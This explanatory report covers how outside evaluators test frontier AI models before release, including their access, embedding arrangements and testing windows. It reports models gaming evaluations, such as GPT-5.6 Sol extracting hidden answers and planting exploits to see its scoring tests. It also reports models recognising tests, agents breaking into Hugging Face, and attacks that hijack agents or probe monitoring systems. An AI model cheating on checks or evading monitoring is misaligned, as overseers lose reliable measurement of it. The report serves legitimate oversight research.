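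In May 2026 METR, an outside evaluator, reviewed Anthropic's report on the risks of AI systems automating AI research and did not think it adequately supported its conclusion. Anthropic had cited a survey about use of its model, and METR objected that the sample was too small and the questions too coarse. METR's own earlier research had also shown how hard it is to get accurate answers to such surveys. METR did not show that Anthropic's conclusion was false, but a developer that says a risk is low has to supply adequate evidence for it.

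### From informal pilots to regular testing

METR did some of the first outside tests for dangerous capabilities in early 2023, when it was a team called ARC Evals at the Alignment Research Center. OpenAI and Anthropic gave it early versions of GPT-4 and Claude. It could not fine-tune GPT-4 and had no access to the version that OpenAI released, which had a longer context and was better at solving problems. OpenAI wrote in GPT-4's system card that a reliable judgement would need tests on the final version, with fine-tuning by the outside team.

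METR later asked people not to call this work an audit. Non-disclosure agreements covered all of it, so METR had no right to share its findings outside the companies. There was also no formal expectation that the findings would affect the release.

In 2024 critics complained that the companies barely used external evaluators, and METR's record supports them. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists its reports on individual models. The list has a gap of almost seventeen months between GPT-4 and Claude in March 2023 and GPT-4o in August 2024. From then until September 2026, METR published eleven reports in partnership with a developer, all on models from OpenAI or Anthropic. It also published three on Chinese models, which it tested without the developers' involvement. METR takes no payment for this work.

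By 2025 OpenAI was using several outside bodies for each major model. It told the Future of Life Institute (2025), a US non-profit that surveys AI companies' safety practices, that the American and British government institutes, METR, Apollo and Pattern Labs (now Irregular) had worked with it to check key risks. For o3, it gave assessors early checkpoints and the final release candidates, whereas ARC Evals never had a final candidate for GPT-4. For GPT-5, OpenAI arranged outside assessments of long autonomous tasks, scheming, planning of laboratory work and offensive hacking, which it described as supplementing the tests it ran under its own safety framework.

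These evaluators still could not see everything that the company's own tests had shown. A developer can partly fill that gap with an attestation, a formal statement about something the evaluator can't check. OpenAI gave METR an attestation that METR's findings did not contradict the company's internal results. For GPT-5, OpenAI's assurances seem to have taken the form of what METR called an "assurance checklist". The public knows little about its wording. Lucas Sato of METR said the group had redacted some of the checklist's details and specific language from its report, but that no redaction had changed METR's conclusions or tone. He also said it was reasonable for the company to review a report not meant as formal oversight.

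An attestation like this can expose an outside evaluator's mistake if the company has evidence that contradicts the evaluator's result. Suppose METR's tests suggest that a model can't finish tasks longer than a few hours, but OpenAI's staff have watched it work alone for two days. OpenAI could not honestly sign. But if its own team has made the same mistake as METR, OpenAI could sign honestly and the attestation wouldn't reveal the mistake. The company also decides what counts as a contradiction, and nobody outside can judge that decision without seeing the wording.

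In 2026 outside evaluators also began to check companies' reasoning and internal controls. For example, Anthropic's staff wrote a report on the risk that Claude Opus 4.6 would sabotage the company's work, and removed some passages before publishing it. METR read the unredacted report, and in its March 2026 review it judged the redactions on four criteria, including how much Anthropic had removed and whether METR agreed with the stated reasons. In a trial review in 2025, METR had also received written answers from Anthropic and interviewed key employees. Two weeks after the Opus 4.6 review, METR announced that one of its staff had spent three weeks attacking the systems Anthropic uses to monitor its own AI agents, and had found several new weaknesses.

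METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol's autonomous capabilities before its release in June, and AISI later included the model in its Zero Energy capability tests.

METR assessed several companies for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* without waiting for a model release. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal model, including the raw reasoning the model writes before it answers, and to non-public information about how staff used and monitored AI. The companies then approved which non-public facts METR could disclose.

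### What governments add

Government institutes have secret information about real attackers, so they may be able to design a test around the step at which people trying to build a weapon have failed. The Forum accepts that outside testing may be particularly helpful in highly specialised or classified areas, where the developer may lack the data or expertise.

They also have security specialists who will keep working at a problem. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes how the American institute looked for ways to attack ChatGPT Agent, a product that can operate a computer for its user. The institute's experts found two previously unknown flaws, and at first thought that other protections made both useless to an attacker. After further analysis, they combined the flaws with a technique for hijacking AI agents, producing an attack that worked about half the time. It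 could have let an attacker control the computer that the agent was using and impersonate the user on other websites.

The institute received early access to the product but did this red teaming on the released system. Neither it nor AISI can use its voluntary agreement with OpenAI to hold back a release.

### How companies came to embed evaluators

In his September 2026 essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued for slower development of the most advanced models, with embedding outside evaluators as the first step. On 12 September, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged to match this step, promising outside researchers "employee level" access. At the end of the month, both companies signed a voluntary accord at the White House, agreeing to work with independent auditors or evaluators.

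The proposal responded to a long-standing complaint from evaluators. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing the final checkpoint just before release comes too late for some dangers, because the company may already have been using the model internally for months. Much of the risk also depends on the company's procedures, such as whether it monitors every use of the model, and a test of the model alone can't measure those. Models may also recognise a test and behave differently in it.

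Apollo's main example is from July 2026, when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a cybersecurity test. Apollo says the problem arose much earlier in development than when outsiders usually test.

Anthropic named the consulting firm Accenture as its first embedded evaluator, with Accenture's AI business, Faculty, leading the work. Anthropic and Accenture already ran a joint business group, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. A group of evaluators had argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies they assess.

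On 15 October Anthropic announced that METR had joined as well, with six researchers. Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) describes the terms. The researchers received company computers, desks and internal tools comparable to those of Anthropic's own risk staff, and employees could talk to them as they would to a colleague. They had no access to customer data, legally privileged material or details of model architecture. Anthropic can require METR to redact information in narrow categories agreed in advance, but it can't veto publication, and METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified.

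OpenAI took longer, and the preparations went badly. In October it fired three employees, saying they had broken its rules on handling sensitive information. Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, told CNBC (*AI's quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight*, 2026) that they believed they were fired for how they had communicated with outside evaluators. OpenAI disputed this. Balesni wrote that his former colleagues were now afraid to speak, which would seriously hamper evaluators who depend on staff to tell them where to look.

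In OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November, the company named four assessors: METR, Apollo, Transluce and Goodfire. Transluce is a non-profit laboratory that studies the behaviour of AI models, and Goodfire is a company that analyses their internal workings. METR is to look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, a form of training in which the model learns from rewards. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes the terms that Apollo and OpenAI announced. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* gives its own. Beside METR's terms at Anthropic, they look like this:

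| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Team or duration | Six people | Six people for four months | Six weeks from early December |
| Access | Like that of Anthropic's own risk staff, with named exceptions | Selected models, checkpoints, training data and monitoring records | A handful of models with raw reasoning, and selected tests and transcripts |
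| Talking to staff | As colleagues | Employees on an approved list | Not among the listed terms |
| Publication | No veto, redactions in set categories | Two reports, with redactions of confidential information | One report, with redactions and nothing on internal-only models |

Transluce says its access is not comparable to an employee's. It has agreed to disclose which requests for more access OpenAI declined. It will also send its full, unredacted findings to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which oversees the company's safety work. Transluce can therefore report to people with authority over OpenAI, but it has no vote on releases.

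In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), outside researchers said the programme fell far short of Altman's promise. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, said only two of the four assessors seemed able to talk to employees and none could read OpenAI's internal messages. If an employee who is not on the approved list contacts Apollo's team, the team must tell OpenAI before any substantive conversation. OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluations exist yet, that assessors can ask to speak to other staff, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. Mowshowitz welcomed the programme and the choice of assessors but thought OpenAI was retreating from Altman's pledge. Goodfire's arrangement looked to him a lot like contract work, since it is mainly for OpenAI's own researchers.

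### What embedding solves and what it costs

An embedded evaluator could check things that a reader of a system card can't, such as whether an earlier checkpoint scored higher, whether the transcripts of failed runs show a misconfigured tool, or whether testing stopped because the launch date arrived. They might also learn this while the company could still change its plans. An attestation would matter less, because the evaluator could look at the internal results directly.

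Even with evaluators embedded at OpenAI, Apollo can't publish what it learns from conversations with staff unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI refuses to attest, Apollo may say so and explain how the refusal limits its conclusions. This protects OpenAI against rumour, but if an employee tells Apollo about a neglected test, the public may learn only that some information is missing.

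METR had wider access at Anthropic for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), a study of how far AI was speeding up the company's research. METR could share its broadest conclusions freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers. METR published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. Readers therefore have to take METR's word for the conclusions instead of Anthropic's. METR was also left with some uncertainty, since much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

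A small team can also have access to more material than it has time to read. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs argued that six people can't audit a leading AI company and would spend most of their time keeping up. Anthropic compares its scheme to the examiners regulators station inside large banks, but Krell noted that banks get whole teams of examiners, with rotating staff and decades of established procedure.

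The investigation of the Hugging Face break-in supports his worry. According to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026), the three researchers had six days on site in total. They had so much material that they gave much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement they described as significantly worse than a human researcher's.

The loss of independence is harder to measure. Embedded evaluators work on the company's computers, beside people whose help they need every day, and may come to share those people's sense of what is normal and what can wait. Bank regulators have the same problem with resident examiners, which is one reason to rotate them. OpenAI also approves the individual evaluators, at least in Transluce's case, and can screen them for security and conflicts of interest. That is a sensible precaution with secret material, but it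 gives OpenAI some say over who examines the company.

Most of this new access concerns misaligned behaviour and the pace of AI research. The published plans include much less on whether a model could help someone build a weapon. In that field Anthropic's main outside specialist is SecureBio, which is in the lowest of the company's three tiers of evaluator. It carries out narrow reviews and needs Anthropic's approval to publish its findings. There is good reason for caution, since a detailed report on what a model knows about viruses could itself be dangerous. But if SecureBio concluded that Anthropic had underestimated a model's abilities in biology, it could tell the public only with Anthropic's consent.

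## How much time have evaluators been given before release?

Outside evaluators have usually had three working days to three weeks with a new model before its release, judging only from cases where a developer or an evaluator published the figure. Testers have told reporters that the time is shrinking, and OpenAI has replied that automation lets it test well in fewer days.

### The windows on record

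Michael Chen's *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models* lists the testing times that developers and evaluators have disclosed. Chen researched the list with Claude Opus 4.6, made corrections after spot checks, and refers readers who need verified figures to the original documents.

In the table below, the rows on Claude Opus 4.6 come from Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for that model, and the row on GPT-5.6 Sol comes from METR's (2026) post on its evaluation. The last row comes from a Financial Times report, as summarised in ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*. The other rows rely on Chen's quotations from system cards and METR's reports. The weekday counts are calculated from the published dates or durations and ignore public holidays. A dash means the source gives no detail. The table uses the American government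 institute's old name, CAISI.

| Model and release | Evaluator | Access before release | Weekdays | Version tested |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1-mini, 12 September 2024 | METR | 28 August to 9 September | 9 | – |
| o1-preview, 12 September 2024 | METR | 3 to 9 September | 5 | – |
| GPT-4.5, February 2025 | METR | 7 days | 5 | Earlier checkpoint |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, February 2025 | METR | Most of the work in one week | About 5 | – |
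| o3 and o4-mini, April 2025 | METR | 15 days (OpenAI) or three weeks (METR) | 10 to 15 | Early and final, across all assessors |
| GPT-5, 7 August 2025 | METR | From 10 July, three weeks of work | 17 | Early and final, across all assessors |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, 29 September 2025 | AISI | From 22 September, less than a week | 5 at most | Early checkpoint |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, November 2025 | METR | From 4 November, two weeks of work | About 10 | – |
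| Claude Opus 4.5, 24 November 2025 | AISI | From 13 November, 8 days | 6 | – |
| Claude Opus 4.5, 24 November 2025 | CAISI | One week | 5 | – |
| Claude Opus 4.6, 5 February 2026 | AISI | 3 working days | 3 | Early checkpoint |
| Claude Opus 4.6, 5 February 2026 | CAISI | One week | 5 | Presumably final |
| Claude Opus 4.6, 5 February 2026 | Apollo | From 24 January, length not given | – | Early checkpoint, then a second one |
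| GPT-5.5, April 2026 | SecureBio | 2 to 9 April | 6 | Two pre-release checkpoints |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, June 2026 | METR | Not given | – | Final checkpoint |
| Claude Mythos 5.1, 1 September 2026 | AISI | None | 0 | None |

The two figures for o3 may describe the same period, since three working weeks are 15 working days. METR first received GPT-5 four weeks before its release. This is the only case in the table where an evaluator may have had a model for 20 business days, which is appropriate for most tests under the EU Code of Practice. Chen could not tell whether METR's access lasted until release day.

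Some entries in the last column are uncertain too. For o3 and GPT-5, OpenAI described what it gave its outside assessors collectively, so it is unclear which versions METR tested. The table lists CAISI's version of Claude Opus 4.6 as "presumably final" because Anthropic wrote that every evaluation in the card refers to the final version unless it specifies otherwise.

A checkpoint can differ from the released model in the abilities an evaluator is testing for. When Anthropic's staff tested several versions of Claude Opus 4.6, some did better on weapons tests and others on hacking or autonomous work. To be cautious, Anthropic used the best score from any version in its final assessment. An outside evaluator who has one or two checkpoints for a few days can't do the same. However, AISI later confirmed that its findings on the early checkpoint seemed to hold for the final model.

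Some companies report giving testers more time, but they don't name the testers. Google DeepMind gave outside groups a version of Gemini 1.5 Pro for "a number of weeks" in early 2024. In the Future of Life Institute's survey of late 2025, OpenAI said the longest continuous access it had given any outside evaluator before release was two to three weeks. Google DeepMind said three to five weeks, and xAI said more than five. Outsiders can't check what Google DeepMind's and xAI's unnamed evaluators did with the extra time. The institute found no mention of outside testing for Meta's Llama 4 or for the models it examined from the Chinese companies DeepSeek and Alibaba.

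### Days with access and days of work

Chen warns that an evaluator who receives a model seven days before its launch may have less than seven days to evaluate it. CAISI had Claude Opus 4.5 for a week, but the system card specifies only "at least 2–3 days of red-teaming" in that time. METR received o1-preview while it was still testing o1-mini, and had to finish testing both on the same day. Evaluators also need to report before the launch for their results to affect it. METR gave OpenAI its preliminary results on GPT-5 six days before the release.

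Usage limits also reduce how much testing evaluators can do in the time they have. In July 2026, Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* reported that researchers often share one connection to the model with other testers. The developer caps the number of requests through that connection, so the researchers soon reach the cap and can't run large tests before the release. Google DeepMind and xAI told the Future of Life Institute that their evaluators had higher limits than ordinary customers.

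In its week with Claude Opus 4.6, CAISI ran the model on hundreds of hacking challenges, watched it help security specialists with real tasks, and found several previously unknown software flaws. This took tens of millions of tokens in total. In its study of computing budgets, AISI allowed up to 50 million tokens for a single cyber task. If the two institutes count tokens in the same way, CAISI used about as much computing in the whole week as AISI used in one of its longest attempts.

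Sometimes an evaluator gets good access and still can't produce a usable number. For GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI gave METR the final checkpoint, a second version called "railfree", the model's raw reasoning, and a guide to setting up OpenAI's own coding software. METR wanted to estimate how long a software task, measured in human working time, the model could complete half the time. But the model cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same scaffold. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer.

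METR's estimate was about 11 hours if it counted the cheating runs as failures and more than 270 hours if it counted them as successes. When METR discarded those runs, the estimate was 71 hours, with a margin of error of 13 to 11,400 hours. METR considered none of these figures robust. It instead relied on OpenAI's other benchmark scores and the general trend to judge that the model was not far ahead of its rivals.

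Some outside work isn't tied to one launch, so it doesn't fit in a table of testing windows. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* describes how both institutes tested several successive versions of a defence against jailbreaks, prompts that get a model to ignore its restrictions. Other work comes after the launch. METR received one version of Anthropic's report on the sabotage risk from Claude Opus 4.6 on 11 February 2026, six days after the model's release.

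### The windows nobody publishes

Chen could include only models whose testing time had been disclosed, which left out many that had been tested by outsiders. The published testing times may therefore be unusually short or long, but it is hard to say which. Evaluators have reason to mention a short window because it explains the limits of their results, while developers have reason to mention a long one. METR, for example, wrote that it had tested o3 in "only three weeks".

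Evaluators are sometimes vague about how long they had. UK AISI and US AISI, as the two government institutes were then called, said their joint test of an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet in October 2024 took place during "a limited period". METR gave no dates for its work on GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve METR's post, though METR wrote that their review led to no changes it considered problematic. Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* describes a contract under which an evaluation firm could not publish confidential information without the developer's consent. It is unknown whether any developer has used such a clause to keep a testing period secret.

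An evaluator may get no time at all. AISI had tested earlier Anthropic models before release, but the Financial Times reported in September 2026 that Anthropic had not submitted Claude Mythos 5.1 to it. Similar American organisations did get access, according to ITPro. Because Anthropic released the model only to approved partners, far fewer people could misuse it than if it had been generally available. But the model also had relaxed safeguards, which makes it more important to know what it can do.

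The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports* quotes Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, who called the decision a "worrying precedent" and thought AISI had more capacity than its American counterpart. AISI had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra only days earlier, which suggests that American companies in general were not shutting it out.

### What the testers complain about

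On 11 April 2025 the Financial Times reported, citing eight people familiar with the matter, that OpenAI had recently given its staff and outside groups just days to evaluate its models, according to Investing.com's *OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing* (2025). City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push* reports that some testers had less than a week, compared with six months for GPT-4 in 2023, and that one of them called the change "reckless".

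OpenAI had committed to testing for misuse, such as help with biological weapons, on versions of its models fine-tuned for the purpose. Such testing takes special data, outside experts and time. According to The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development*, the Financial Times found that OpenAI had done these tests only on older and weaker models. OpenAI's safety report on o3-mini gave a result for a fine-tuned version of GPT-4o but none for newer models.

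The comparison with GPT-4 exaggerates the drop in outside evaluators' testing time. The six months covered the whole testing effort. OpenAI began recruiting outside experts in August 2022, about seven months before launch, but how long each of them could use the model is unknown. METR had three weeks with o3, longer than the "days" that the Financial Times' sources described, so those sources were probably talking about other testers, including OpenAI's own. That makes the newspaper's report valuable, because companies hardly ever publish how long their in-house teams had for testing.

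Fifteen months later the complaint had spread beyond OpenAI. Some testers told Axios they were getting far less time than before, in some cases days instead of weeks. Axios did not say how many testers it spoke to or which models they meant, so nobody can match their accounts to the table.

Axios' sources thought several pressures were making the lack of time worse. Harder tests use more computing power, which evaluators have to pay for. Chris Canal, who runs the evaluation company EquiStamp, said a client had asked for a harder version of a popular hacking benchmark that would require models to exploit serious unpublished flaws. To build it responsibly, he would have to buy such flaws for $50,000 to $100,000 each, bidding against the Russian and North Korean governments. Lawrence Chan, a former METR researcher, attributed both the short testing windows and the limited access to the fact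 that companies share their models voluntarily, so evaluators "have to stay on their good side".

### Apollo and Claude Opus 4.6

Few evaluators have declined to report because they lacked time, but Apollo came close in early 2026. Anthropic gave it one early checkpoint of Claude Opus 4.6 on Saturday 24 January and a second on 26 January, then released the model on 5 February. Chen writes that Apollo has indicated it had less testing time than those dates suggest.

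In preliminary tests Apollo found no egregious misalignment, but the model's output often included remarks that it might be in a test. Good behaviour during a suspected test is little evidence of how a model would behave otherwise. Apollo decided that it would learn little more without substantial new experiments, which would have taken significant time to develop. It gave no formal assessment. In a summary it helped write for the system card, Apollo told readers not to treat its work as evidence for or against the model's alignment.

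AISI tested the same model for three working days and found no instances of the one behaviour it looked for, sabotage of AI safety research. The model's output mentioned the possibility of a test in only 2.3% of interactions, down from about 11% for its two predecessors. But when AISI asked the model which of two conversations was a test, it answered correctly 80% of the time. AISI acknowledged that it had tried a limited number of scenarios and that the model might behave differently when it recognised a test.

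AISI ran an existing set of tasks to answer a narrow question, which is possible in three days. Apollo thought its existing methods no longer worked on this model and that it would have to invent new ones, which takes longer.

It would be unfair to blame the missing assessment on lack of time alone. Apollo did not claim in the summary that Anthropic had refused it more time, and more time would have helped only if Apollo had found a way around the model's suspicion. Anthropic released the model even though it described the engagement as inconclusive and wrote that it remained interested in further testing with Apollo.

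### How the developers answer

OpenAI told the Financial Times that it had become more efficient. Johannes Heidecke, its head of safety systems, said the company had found a good balance between speed and thoroughness, partly by automating tests. A former member of its technical staff had criticised it for testing checkpoints instead of final models. OpenAI replied that the checkpoints were nearly identical to the models it released. According to The Decoder, it also said that no standard requires fine-tuning, and that the company follows best practice and documents its methods openly.

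By the summer of 2026 OpenAI was making a stronger claim, writing in its announcement of GPT-5.6 that it had put the models and their safeguards through its "most extensive evaluation period yet", combining human red teaming with large-scale automated tests. Testing can be extensive without any particular team having long to do it, and METR's post has no dates to show how long its team had.

Anthropic has been more open about time pressure. It described its arrangement with outside testers for Claude Sonnet 4.5 as "fairly short notice", according to Chen. In the Opus 4.6 system card, it claimed its most comprehensive safety evaluation so far, but admitted that staff working under time pressure had used the new model to debug the test software, analyse results and fix problems. Anthropic saw no significant risk from this in Opus 4.6, but warned that staff on compressed schedules may accept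 code changes they don't fully understand, which could let a misaligned model influence the tests meant to measure it. Anthropic also skipped three of the 40 challenges in a public hacking test because of infrastructure and timing constraints.

Automation does let a team do more in the same number of days. Anthropic's automated audit of Opus 4.6 ran about 2,400 investigations, which no human team could have done in a few weeks. A version of the older Claude Opus 4.5 both questioned the model and graded its behaviour. But automation works best for tests that someone has already designed, and Anthropic noted that in an earlier exercise it had needed people to read transcripts before it could tell dangerously misaligned models from merely erratic ones. Heidecke's answer works well for repeating last year's tests on this year's model, but it doesn't help much with a problem like Apollo's, where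 someone had to think of a new experiment.

### Have the windows become shorter?

METR's work with OpenAI is the longest series with the same evaluator and developer. METR had about a week with o1-preview in September 2024 and with GPT-4.5 the following February. It had about three weeks with o3 and with GPT-5, then two weeks with GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. METR's time therefore tripled in the same months that the Financial Times was reporting cuts, and fell somewhat afterwards. How long METR had with GPT-5.6 Sol is unknown.

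AISI's time to test Anthropic's models appears to have shrunk, from under a week for Sonnet 4.5 and eight days for Opus 4.5 to three working days for Opus 4.6 and none for Mythos 5.1, but four data points are too few to establish a trend. One of them is also reported second-hand, and the Opus 4.6 figure may be incomplete. It covers only the misalignment tests, and Anthropic lists AISI and CAISI together as having also examined weapons, hacking and safeguards, so AISI may have spent longer on the model in total.

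On this evidence, the time outside evaluators get before release has been short since 2024 and has varied without a clear trend. No evaluator in the table has reported a longer period of work since METR's three weeks with GPT-5. The testers who told the Financial Times and Axios that their own time had shrunk may well be right, but the published figures are not enough to confirm or refute this.

Evaluators may get less testing done in the same amount of time than they used to, because the tasks have become longer. GPT-6 Astra typically needed nearly two days to solve AISI's Zero Energy network, so an evaluator with one week could do about four such runs in sequence. Running many at once would solve the problem, unless the developer's usage caps prevent it.

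The release date is also becoming a less useful deadline, as Apollo Research points out in arguing for embedded evaluators. OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute that outsiders finished safety testing GPT-5 after the company had put the model into broad internal use, whereas xAI said that outsiders finished testing Grok 4 before broad internal use. The team that Apollo is placing inside OpenAI will stay for four months, according to Mowshowitz. That is several times longer than any window in the table, and it doesn't depend on a launch.

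## What does more time let a team find?

Extra days with a model help a team only if it can use them to try something new. Part of any testing period goes to connecting the model, fixing software and writing the report, which take about as long whether or not the model is dangerous. The benefit of more time therefore depends on how much of that work the team could do beforehand and how many ideas it still had to try when time ran out.

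### The stages of an evaluation

An evaluation usually has seven stages, though teams move back and forth between them:

| Stage | What the team does | What more staff or AI agents can shorten | What they can't |
|---|---|---|---|
| Design or adapt tasks | Chooses stand-ins for the harm and writes tests for them | Writing test software, drafting many tasks at once | Finding specialists, timing people on the tasks |
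| Connect the model | Links the developer's system to the test software | Very little | Waiting for access and for the developer's answers |
| Debug | Tries a few tasks and repairs what breaks | Reading error messages, fixing code | Noticing faults that produce no error |
| Run | Has the model attempt every task several times | The total running time, by running attempts side by side | The length of one attempt, the developer's usage caps |
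| Read transcripts | Looks for broken tasks, cheating and near misses | Picking out the suspicious runs | Judging the doubtful ones |
| Rerun | Repeats tests after a repair or on a new checkpoint | The same as in the first run | Working out what to change |
| Write up | Draws conclusions and sends them for checking | Drafting | Review by advisers and by the developer |

AISI tries to finish the first stage before it has a model to test. Its staff document, review and approve their experiments in advance, and even draft the report of results. They can only choose the final prompts and settings after trying the model. The preparation matters because quality checks and reporting take longer than the tests themselves, extending a few days of automated testing to one to two weeks.

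More computing power shortens the running stage. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) mentions Hawk, a platform METR built for running evaluations at very large scale in the cloud and has released for others to use. But more computers don't make a single attempt any shorter, and a tester who wants to improve the scaffold has to see how one attempt went before deciding what to change for the next. On a task like Zero Energy, where GPT-6 Astra typically took nearly two days, a team could fit two rounds into five full days, even if it ran fifty copies at once to get more transcripts from each round.

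Ten engineers could use those two rounds better than two engineers could, since each could follow a different idea. But they would have to know the tasks and the scaffold already, because someone who joins halfway through a two-week test may spend most of the remaining time learning them.

### Two weeks with GPT-5.1-Codex-Max

In November 2025 METR published a dated record of its two weeks with GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, an OpenAI coding model. It received an early checkpoint on the 4th and another on the 7th. On the 5th it sent OpenAI questions about how the company had trained and used the model, and by the 10th it had answers to the most important ones. METR learned on the 11th that the second checkpoint was the final one. On the 12th it learned that a bug might have affected that checkpoint and that METR should ideally rerun its tests. It sent OpenAI a preliminary report on the 14th and published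 the final report on the 19th.

Apart from a few results on the early checkpoint, METR collected everything in the published report after the bug notice, in at most a week. The first eight days still helped, because METR's staff read many of the early checkpoint's failed runs to see whether the model or the task was at fault. They found that some tasks relied on tools the agent didn't have or gave ambiguous instructions.

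METR measured the model's time horizon, which is the length of task, in human working time, that a model has a 50% chance of completing. Its estimate was 2 hours 42 minutes with every task included, and 3 hours 28 minutes without seven broken ones. METR expected the figure to rise somewhat more if it found and removed other spurious failures.

AI clearly shortened the reading stage. METR used a monitor built on GPT-5 to look for cheating in 385 runs. It flagged 27, and METR's staff read those and confirmed 14. The same monitor had caught 95% of the cases in a collection of known cheating by other models. METR (2025) described similar monitoring of models' written reasoning that summer. A monitor that catches known tricks may still miss a new one, and judging why an honest attempt failed is harder than spotting cheating. METR did the harder task for GPT-4o in 2024, when it sorted 152 failed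 runs by whether the mistake was real, spurious or the result of a tradeoff.

METR didn't finish comparing scaffolds. It wanted to know whether the model would perform better with OpenAI's own coding software, Codex, than with METR's usual scaffold, but for infrastructure reasons it could not run both on exactly the same tasks. In preliminary results, the model did much worse with Codex, with a time horizon below one hour. The model also seemed to do worse with a simple scaffold that condensed its history, but METR noted that it had put far less work into that scaffold than into its main one. A fair comparison would have needed time to tune the simple scaffold.

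METR also had very few tasks that would take a person more than 20 hours. It tested the model on two, a program that tells people when and where to stargaze and a text adventure game, and scored the attempts by hand. Across the two checkpoints, the model failed all five attempts at each task.

None of these gaps changed METR's conclusion. METR was assessing whether OpenAI's models could soon speed up AI research more than tenfold, or keep themselves running without human control. Even its aggressive forecast for six months ahead put the time horizon below 20 hours, which it considered too low for either. The models were far enough below the thresholds that a few broken tasks hardly mattered, but broken tasks would matter a great deal for a model that scored just short of one.

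METR used only simple scaffolds in its short test of o3 and o4-mini, according to TechCrunch's *OpenAI partner says it had relatively little time to test*, and it expected more elicitation effort to produce higher scores.

### Three readings of GPT-5.6 Sol

METR estimated GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon at 11, 71 or more than 270 hours, depending only on how it scored the runs in which the model cheated. More days of testing might not have settled which estimate was right. METR counts a run as cheating when the model raises its score by exploiting bugs in the test environment or by using a strategy that the task forbids. In one task, the model hid exploits in its intermediate submissions to reveal the tests METR planned to score it with.

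METR usually counts such runs as failures, which gave 11.3 hours, with a margin of error of 5 to 40 hours. That is roughly level with the older Claude Opus 4.6, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*, whereas 270 hours is nearly seven working weeks. Counting such a run as a success gives the model too much credit, because reading the answer in a hidden file doesn't show that it can do the task. Counting it as a failure may give the model too little credit, because it might have done the task honestly if it hadn't found a shortcut. Discarding the run avoids both assumptions, but it left METR with no data on several of the long tasks that are most useful for assessing a strong model.

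More days would help with part of this. The team could close the loophole, reword the instructions and run the task again. METR believes that its scaffold's prompts and the exact wording of a task can influence how often a model cheats, so these changes might have brought the three readings closer together. But a model that is good at finding loopholes may find another one, and the team would have to run the task and read the results again after each fix.

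A longer testing period would not have solved every problem. The highest reading was far outside the range that METR's tasks can measure reliably, and writing longer tasks takes months. METR also considers it impossible to tell, in an ordinary pre-release evaluation, whether a later model that seems to misbehave less is better behaved or has learned to evade the company's monitoring. That requires deep access to the company's internal systems.

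### A worked illustration

The numbers in this illustration are invented. Suppose a model has a dangerous capability, and a team needs to find the right method, such as a particular tool or way of splitting up the task, to reveal it. The team spends the first five days on setup. On each day after that, it has a 10% chance of finding the method. Its chance of missing the capability over a window of T days is then

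m = 0.9^(T − 5)

With eight days, the team has three productive days and misses the capability 73% of the time (0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9). With 20 days, it has 15 productive days and misses the capability 21% of the time.

Now suppose there is also a 20% chance that the team lacks a skill it needs to find the method. The chance of missing the capability in 20 days rises to 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.21, or about 37%, and it can't fall below 20% however long the team works.

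A developer who reads the result doesn't know whether the model has the capability. Suppose the developer thought beforehand that there was a 30% chance. If the team never reports a capability that isn't there, the chance that the model has it after a test that found nothing is

0.3 × m / (0.3 × m + 0.7)

Imagine 100 such models, 30 of which have the capability. In eight days the team would miss it in about 22 of those 30. It would also find nothing in the other 70. That makes 92 models with a clean result, and 22 of them, or 24%, are dangerous. The same sum for the other cases gives:

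| Case | Chance of missing the capability | Chance the model has it after a clean result |
|---|---|---|
| 8 days | 73% | 24% |
| 8 days, with four of the five setup days done in advance | 48% | 17% |
| 20 days | 21% | 8% |
| 20 days, with a 20% chance that the team lacks the skill | 36% | 14% |
| Unlimited time, with the same doubt about skill | 20% | 8% |

The eight-day test should only slightly lower the developer's estimate of the chance, from 30% to 24%. Preparing in advance, as AISI does, helps a lot in a short window because it more than doubles the productive days. A team whose skill is in doubt gives about as much reassurance with unlimited time as a team known to be skilled gives in 20 days.

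The length of the test matters less for a model that nobody suspects of having a dangerous capability. If the developer initially put the chance at 5%, an eight-day test that found nothing would lower it to just under 4%, and a 20-day test that found nothing would lower it to about 1%.

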